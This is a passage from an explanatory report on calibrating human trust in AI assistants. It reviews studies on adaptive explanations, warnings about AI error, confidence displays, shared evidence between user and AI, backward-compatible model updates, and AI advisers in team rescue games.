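In the main experiments, each rating determined how the assistant presented its next answer. After a rating of 4 or lower, the assistant added a supporting explanation of three or four sentences on why its answer was right, and people had to wait 15 seconds before answering. After a 9 or 10, it kept its answer but added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. For example, after diagnosing laryngitis, the assistant added that pain near the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis. After ratings from 5 to 8, it added nothing.

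Separate groups saw no explanations or saw one with every problem. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The ranges below cover laypeople with each version of the AI and doctors, and compare the adaptive assistant with no explanations:

| | Supporting explanation after low ratings | Counter-explanation after high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance fell 13–31% | Over-reliance fell 10–23% |
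| Under-reliance plus over-reliance | Fell 9–38% | Fell 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final answers | Rose 10–19% | Rose 8–20% |

These results cover only problems where the person's trust was low or high and their first answer differed from the AI's. The gain in accuracy over the whole session would therefore be smaller than the reported gain of up to 20%. People did better with the two kinds of explanation combined than with either kind alone.

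Showing explanations on every problem was less useful. Doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations, and laypeople who highly trusted the overconfident AI did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw none.

The researchers also tried pauses on the science questions. After a high rating, people had to wait ten seconds between seeing the AI's answer and giving their own, which reduced over-reliance. After a low rating, the screen showed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared. The AI did no extra thinking in that time, and the message didn't help. A pause can't mislead anyone with a false argument, but it probably helps only people who can find the mistake themselves.

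### Did the explanations inform people or just persuade them?

An explanation that restores trust might also persuade people when the advice is wrong. The experiment allowed for this, because the researchers had GPT-4o write a convincing case for each option, including the wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. People answered 37% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation.

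The supporting explanations in *Adjust for Trust* did more than persuade people, because the sum of under-reliance and over-reliance fell in all three settings. Persuasion alone would have raised over-reliance about as much as it lowered under-reliance. In the setting where the sum fell 38%, over-reliance must have fallen too, because under-reliance never fell by more than 31%. In the setting with the smallest improvement, the explanations probably persuaded some people to accept wrong answers. If the figures are percentage points, the sum fell by 9 there while under-reliance fell by at least 13, so over-reliance rose by at least 4.

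The accuracy figures also suggest that the explanations did more than persuade people to follow the AI. The simulated AI's mistakes were random, so we can estimate that when a layperson disagreed with it, the more accurate version was right about 55% of the time and the overconfident version about 47%. Blindly following the AI more often would therefore have improved people's accuracy very little with the more accurate version and slightly reduced it with the overconfident one. Yet the largest improvements came with the overconfident version, so the explanations must have helped people tell good advice from bad. People may have been able to do this because they had university degrees and the questions came from school science. A false argument about an unfamiliar subject could be much harder to recognize.

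The researchers repeated the experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 60 laypeople. With adaptive explanations, under-reliance after low ratings was 44% rather than 65%, and over-reliance after high ratings was 42% rather than 56%. The results don't include over-reliance after low ratings, which would rise if the explanations persuaded people to accept wrong answers. To find a counter-explanation, the assistant searched the model's ten attempts at each question for an argument for the other answer. If all ten attempts gave the same answer, it had no counter-argument to show, even if that answer was wrong.

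An ordinary assistant would also have difficulty because its users, unlike the study's participants, would not learn the right answer after every problem or keep reporting their trust. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the history of answers instead, their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings, and none of the methods was good at detecting low or high trust. The fixed thresholds are also crude, because a trust rating of 9 is too high for an AI that is right 64% of the time but may suit one that is right 95% of the time.

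### Telling people to be sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a simpler approach, telling people to be careful before they start. In the study, 131 people classified 216 images with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first third of the session. Its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% in the second third, then returned to 90% in the last. Everyone heard beforehand that the AI was good but could make errors. The researchers also told one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

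The instruction made almost no difference. The cautious group followed 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the correct advice, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group. After allowing for how well each person did without advice, Peters and Scharlau found that the cautious group benefited slightly less from correct advice and was not reliably better protected against wrong advice. Both groups did worse while the advice was poor and recovered when it improved. Their trust ratings are harder to interpret, because trust rose after the decline according to the paper's abstract but fell according to its discussion.

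*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment in which a warning did help. 175 students diagnosed an invented disease by judging which of two colours was more common in a tissue sample. The AI was always wrong about one kind of sample and right about the rest. Students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with 20% for students told that 80% were correct and 29% for students told neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. The warned students did no worse when the AI was right.

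The two experiments' results may differ because Vicente and Matute compared a warning with no warning, while everyone in the other experiment knew that the AI could make errors. Vicente and Matute's students could also check the advice by looking at the sample. Knowing how often the AI failed was not enough to make them check. The unwarned students followed its wrong advice most often, even though they later estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the warned students' 27%.

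Warnings can also lead people to reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on logic questions from a law school admission test and on the number of beans in a jar. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and others got guidance that didn't state the answer outright. These measures reduced over-reliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 people, information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered trust in the models but did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on them.

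### Showing how sure the AI is

Unlike a warning, which covers all of an assistant's advice, a confidence figure applies to one answer, so in principle people can follow the AI when its confidence is high and check the answer when it is low. Papantonis and Belle's earlier study, *Why not both?* (2023), supports this. They asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Showing the model's confidence was enough to improve people's accuracy, and adding explanations helped them understand the model.

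But a confidence figure helps only if people can do better than the AI when its confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which people accepted confident recommendations more often but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also cites research in which people's acceptance depended more on an AI's observed accuracy than on its stated confidence, which fits the earlier evidence on outcome feedback.

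Some displays of uncertainty may discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the model more often but were no better at detecting its errors. When the display showed uncertainty about the relations in an answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. Explaining the uncertainty may not solve this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

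A more promising approach is to adjust the AI's stated confidence to take account of the user's own. People often combine the two, and even an accurate confidence figure can mislead them if it is high when their own doubts are justified. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people played an online card game with an AI's help. They did better when the AI's confidence was better aligned with theirs, and adjusting it to take account of theirs improved their results. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that alignment also makes it easier to learn when to follow the AI. A coding assistant could use this method only if it knew how sure the programmer was, and coding assistants don't normally ask.

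### When the user and the AI have the same evidence

All these remedies assume that trust should match the AI's reliability. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that matching the two isn't always the most accurate policy. Suppose the programmer suspects the discount code because a comment in the file blames it, and the assistant agrees with her after reading the same comment. If she treats its agreement as independent evidence, she counts the comment twice.

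In their model, a person chooses between two answers by adding up evidence. If she ignores any overlap with the AI, she calculates

total evidence = her evidence + w × the AI's evidence

Evidence here means log-odds, a scale on which independent clues can be added. The weight w represents trust, with w = 1 for full trust, although in this report's terms it is closer to reliance.

Suppose the programmer has ten equally useful clues and is right 75% of the time on her own. The assistant has five such clues, so it is right 68% of the time on its own. The model gives these results for her final accuracy:

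| Assistant's clues that she already has | She ignores it (w = 0) | One-third weight | Full weight (w = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 5 | 75.0% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 75.0% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 1/3 |
| All 5 | 75.0% | 74.8% | 73.9% | 0 |

The assistant is equally reliable in every row, but the best weight ranges from zero to one. If λ is the share of the assistant's evidence that she already has, and s is the strength of its evidence divided by the strength of hers, the best weight is

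w = (1 − λ) / (1 − λs)

With four shared clues, this gives 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. If the assistant knows more than she does and their evidence overlaps, the best weight is above 1, because she has to make up for giving her own evidence too much weight.

This argument against matching trust to reliability works only if she overlooks the overlap. If she allowed for it correctly, full trust would be best. The losses in the example are also small, about one percentage point or less.

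Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first alone and then again after seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Even so, they gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the ideal weight.

To estimate the benefit of better trust, the researchers simulated a rule that picked the more probable answer whenever a worker and the AI disagreed. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers had followed it in 70%. The rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, close to GPT-4o's own 88.4%. But it used GPT-4o's measured accuracy on each question, which the workers didn't know, so people may not be able to gain as much by adjusting their trust. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, probably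 because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and reject bad arguments.

These data don't show that too little trust was useful. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with the workers'. In the model, a person who fully trusts the AI and ignores overlap can do worse with it than without it only if more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. At the weight these workers gave the AI, that threshold rises to 86%. The workers also seem to have made some allowance for overlap. Their main problem with GPT-4o was that they trusted it too little.

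### Which remedies could help after irrelevant suggestions

All the advice in these experiments was about the question in front of the participant, so none of it was irrelevant. A supporting explanation could still help if it gives the reason a suggestion matters now. "This changes the total on invoices with several lines" might have made the programmer stop at the sixth box, but arguing that "total" is a clearer name than "t" would only give her more to read. The reason would have to be visible before she opens the suggestion, because she now closes every box unread, whereas participants in *Adjust for Trust* saw every answer whether they trusted the AI or not.

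Counter-explanations, forced pauses and instructions to be sceptical address only wrong suggestions. The programmer already rejects everything, so she doesn't need more reasons to hesitate. Pauses would also make irrelevant suggestions waste more of her time. In the earlier example, a ten-second wait with each suggestion would raise the share that must be useful from one in six to one in three.

Showing how likely a suggestion is to be correct wouldn't help either, because the assistant could truthfully give the offer to rename "t" a very high figure. It would need to estimate separately whether the suggestion is relevant to her task, and if it could do that well, it could hold back irrelevant suggestions instead of labelling them. Kong and colleagues recommend reducing overlap, but this applies mainly to redundant suggestions, because it favours advice based on something the user doesn't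 already know.

A single trust rating also can't show which remedy to use. The programmer might give the assistant 3 out of 10 after five irrelevant suggestions or after five wrong ones. If the assistant responded with a longer argument for its next suggestion, that could help her if the earlier ones were wrong but annoy her if they were irrelevant. To find out which problem she had, it could ask one more question, such as whether its last suggestion was relevant to her work.

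## Shared assistants and model updates in teams

After a developer updates an assistant's model, what a user has learned about when to trust it may no longer hold. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it about elderly patients. An update then raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes about elderly patients, and she accepts its bad advice because of her experience with the old version.

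### A more accurate update that lowers scores

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether boxes were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Players could accept it or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on boxes that were both blue and square.

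Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update added no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, it fixed old errors but introduced new ones. These players had to relearn where Marvin failed, so they did worse than people who kept the less accurate version. Their scores dropped after the update and then levelled off.

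The researchers measure this difference with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old Marvin is right about 80 boxes out of 100, and a player has learned exactly which ones. She accepts its answer on those 80 and computes the other 20. Two updates could both reach 85% accuracy:

| | Right where the old version was right (of 80) | Right where the old version was wrong (of 20) | Compatibility | Her earnings if she doesn't change her habits |
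|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 0 | | $3.20 |
| Update with no new errors | 80 | 5 | 100% | $3.20 |
| Update with 12 new errors | 68 | 17 | 85% | $0.80 |

The update with new errors costs her three-quarters of her earnings until she adapts. If she learned exactly where the new version fails, she would earn $3.40, only 20 cents more than before the update, while a single wrong acceptance loses 16 cents. The game's payoffs therefore make new errors very expensive compared with the benefit of the update. An incompatible update could still be worth having where most mistakes waste a few seconds.

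Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that an updated model will be compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, loan defaults or deaths in hospital, then trained replacements on 5,000. The replacements performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The researchers then penalized new models during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one reduced accuracy more.

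### When relevance changes after an update

The same reasoning probably applies to relevance, but the researchers didn't test this. Marvin was sometimes wrong but never irrelevant, and they measured earnings, not trust.

Suppose a coding assistant labels its suggestions as bug fixes or tidying, and the programmer has learned to open only the bug fixes. An update changes how many of each are relevant to her work:

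| | Relevant before the update | Relevant after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes (50 shown, all opened) | 45 | 30 |
| Tidying (50 shown, none opened) | 5 | 35 |
| All suggestions | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

The assistant has improved overall, but she now reads 30 relevant suggestions instead of 45 and misses 35 instead of 5. If we apply the compatibility score to relevance, the update scores 70% at best, because the new version can match the old one on at most 30 relevant bug fixes and 5 relevant tidying suggestions.

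She will probably notice soon that the bug fixes have got worse, because she still reads them, but she doesn't read the tidying suggestions and so can't notice that they have improved. Old distrust may therefore last longer than old trust when relevance changes. When accuracy changes, old trust could last longer, since people who don't learn the outcomes may go on accepting plausible errors for a long time. Bansal's players saw their earnings after every round, so they had a better chance to adapt than most office workers would.

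### One adviser for three people

In a team, an assistant also has to be relevant to people doing different jobs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, studied this in its programme Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 113 teams of three rescued victims from a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. A medic diagnosed injuries, an engineer cleared rubble, and a transporter searched for victims and carried them out. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human one, and 84 had one of six AI advisers. According to *TRIBE* (2026), a later analysis of the teams' communication, each team played two missions, each with two minutes of planning and 15 minutes of play.

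In Bendell, Williams and colleagues' *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (2023), AI advisers sent text messages to one, two or all three players. The advisers could see what players did but didn't know where undiscovered victims were. Some messages were specific, such as advice that one player ask for help with a critically injured victim.

In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) found that 30% of the advisers' messages were encouragement, compared with 6.5% that reported the mission's progress and 3.2% that shared information such as a victim's location. In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes and "Great job adapting your behavior!" another 11 times, or about one message of encouragement every 18 seconds. Such messages come close to irrelevant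 suggestions because they don't help anyone decide what to do next.

Teams scored lower when encouragement made up a larger share of their messages (a correlation of −0.24) and higher when more of the messages shared information (0.32) or reported progress (0.25). Williams and colleagues suggest that players may have found the encouragement distracting or irrelevant. But the messages were not randomly assigned, and an adviser may encourage a team most when it is struggling. The three correlations are also not independent, since a larger share of encouragement leaves a smaller share for other messages.

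### Which advice teams followed

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, checked whether teams changed their behaviour after particular messages from one of the six advisers. When a player kept failing to respond to a teammate's requests, the adviser told the team, and players then left fewer requests unanswered in 12 of 18 missions. When a player had at least five requests outstanding, the adviser suggested that someone help, but the number of such backlogs fell in only 2 of 20 missions.

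The two messages dealt with much the same problem, and the researchers suggest that the second may have been "simply irrelevant to the team's goals and plans". Teams' final scores were correlated with unresponsive players but had almost no correlation with backlogs. Researchers rarely explain ignored advice by its irrelevance, but there are other explanations here. The report was about a particular player, who may have felt responsible, whereas the suggestion left open who should act. The adviser also stepped in when things were going badly, so some improvement could have happened anyway. Only 13 teams used this adviser.

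It also congratulated players, at most once per mission, when they had just moved a victim to a treatment area. In every mission, teams completed activities more often after the congratulations than before. This may mean that specific, infrequent praise does no harm, or that teams speed up as a mission goes on. Bendell and colleagues (2023) found that, among teams with the same adviser, teams rescued fewer critically injured victims when encouragement made up a larger share of the adviser's messages. Their analysis tested many combinations on about 14 teams per adviser, so some of its results are probably due to chance.

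The AI advisers seem to have helped weaker teams most. In the 2024 analysis, teams whose members had low scores for both game skills and teamwork did better with an AI adviser than with none, while the strongest teams may have done slightly worse with one. But splitting the 14 human-advised teams and 15 unadvised teams by ability leaves only a few teams in each group.

### How the researchers measured trust

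Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, list four measures of trust from the rescue experiment. Two covered trust in the adviser's recommendations and explanations. The other two covered whether the adviser had improved the team's performance and coordination, which is closer to usefulness than to trust.

Bendell, Williams and colleagues' *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) describes a later ASIST experiment that measured trust more directly. Teams of three completed 1,095 bomb-disposal missions with one of two AI advisers. Afterwards, players rated statements such as "I felt comfortable depending on the advisor" and "I think the AI Advisor is trustworthy" from 1 to 7. After allowing for members' abilities, a team's score accounted for a further 28% to 40% of the variation in how teams rated themselves, but at most 1.3% of the variation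 in how they rated the adviser.

Players therefore gave the adviser little credit when they won and little blame when they lost. That may have been sensible, because the advisers had no large effect on performance overall. The advisers also had no memory of earlier missions, so someone who had played dozens of times could get the same simple advice as a beginner, long after it had become redundant.

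### Does one person's distrust spread?

None of these experiments shows whether one member's bad experience lowers the others' trust. The bomb-disposal study averaged the three players' ratings, and three ratings of 4 have the same average as ratings of 7, 4 and 1. The average therefore can't show whether one player distrusted the adviser, let alone whether that distrust spread to the others.

Theory gives reasons to expect some spread. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a team's mood affects trust, citing the theory of emotional contagion, which holds that people pick up their teammates' moods. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) note in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that Lee and See's model also includes other people's attitudes among the influences on trust.

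To test whether distrust spreads through conversation, researchers could have an AI assistant send irrelevant messages to one randomly chosen member of each team, then ask the other two how much they trust it. Only some teams would be able to talk. If the teammates' trust fell only in those teams, distrust must have spread through conversation. The questions should also separate trust in the assistant from trust in the person who uses it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) does this by asking people separately about a human adviser, the adviser's AI and the two as a team.

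If distrust does spread, it could help or harm the team. A warning from the programmer might save her colleagues from reading dozens of offers to rename variables. But if she mostly sees suggestions about money and a colleague mostly sees suggestions about tests, her opinion of the assistant could be accurate for her own work but quite wrong for his.

### Managing trust from one job to the next

CHAI-T is a framework for managing trust over repeated work with an AI. It has four parts:

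- **Inputs:** the characteristics of the people, the AI and the setting.
- **Team processes:** activities such as planning, coordinating and checking one another's work.
- **Trust:** people's trust in the AI, which both affects these processes and results from them.
- **Outputs:** results such as better collaboration or performance.

Work proceeds in episodes, and the trust and outputs from one episode carry into the next. McGrath and colleagues describe an AI that monitors equipment such as a radio telescope. When it detects an odd reading that it can't identify, it alerts a person, who acts on the alert or gives the AI feedback. That ends the episode, and the person begins the next one with more or less trust than before.

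Explanations and close monitoring might build well-founded trust early on but take up time without helping later, once the team knows what the AI can do. A team of programmers could treat each bug as an episode. They would tell the assistant what they were trying to fix, check its suggestions closely at first, and use what they learned to decide how closely to check its suggestions for the next bug.

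The CHAI-T framework paper reports no experiment. McGrath and colleagues say they are testing ways to build specific models from the framework in scientific work, and that processes from human teams may not carry over to teams with an AI. The framework is also too flexible to test as a whole, because other researchers have identified more than 470 possible influences on trust in AI, and CHAI-T allows different ones to matter in different teams and at different stages. A team's experience could count against the framework only if the team first predicted something specific, such as that explanations raise trust in the first month but not the sixth.

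### What a team can do

A team can agree on when the assistant may make suggestions and who receives them. It might allow warnings about possible bugs at any time, hold tidying suggestions until a commit, and send each suggestion only to the person working on that code. The studies on timing looked at people working individually, and none tested a rule that a team had agreed on. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe an experiment that would compare unsolicited advice with advice given on request. Four teams of three would play 36 games each over six weeks, and the researchers would record whether teams followed the advice and how helpful they found it. The experiment would last long enough for habits to form, but it would have too few teams for a precise comparison.

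Teams can also record how useful suggestions are for each type of task. A single total isn't enough, because encouragement and information had opposite relationships with performance in the ASIST analyses. Pooling records makes the estimates more precise. If half of all tidying suggestions are relevant, one programmer who has seen 25 of them could misjudge the share by 20 percentage points, while four programmers who have seen 100 between them would usually be within 10. Pooling helps only if their tasks are similar. No one has tested whether such records improve anyone's trust.

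A user who dismisses a suggestion could tell the assistant whether it was irrelevant, wrong, badly timed or something she already had. Each reason calls for a different response. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes how the ASIST software allowed this kind of exchange by letting players answer an adviser's messages with preset replies. But the experiments didn't isolate the effect of these replies, and the bomb-disposal advisers retained nothing between missions. Giving a reason also takes time, so it may be better to ask about only a few dismissals.

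A colleague can check a sample of ignored suggestions and a sample of accepted ones. Suppose a team ignores 200 suggestions in a month and accepts 60. If 3 in a sample of 20 ignored suggestions were worth accepting, the team probably missed about 30 good ones. If 2 in a sample of 20 accepted suggestions were wrong, it probably accepted about 6 bad ones. These estimates are rough, and the team could plausibly have missed anywhere from 6 to 76 good suggestions. Hospital studies show that such checks can find serious problems, such as the kidney alerts that clinicians wrongly dismissed, but they don't show that the checks restore trust.

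After an update, the team can test the new version on saved examples from its own work. Each example needs a note of what the person was trying to do, because the code alone may not show whether a suggestion was relevant. The team should compare the versions on each type of task and count the cases that only the old version handled well. Bansal's experiment supports looking for these new failures, but it didn't test this procedure. Developers may release updates too often for a team to run the comparison by hand.

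Someone then has to tell the people who stopped reading suggestions, such as the programmer who never opens the tidying ones. In the chemical-plant experiments, students who learned the true precision of their alarms generally took it into account, so a precision figure from her own team might persuade her to look again. But those students had used the alarms for only a few minutes, and a figure alone may not change a habit she has had for months.
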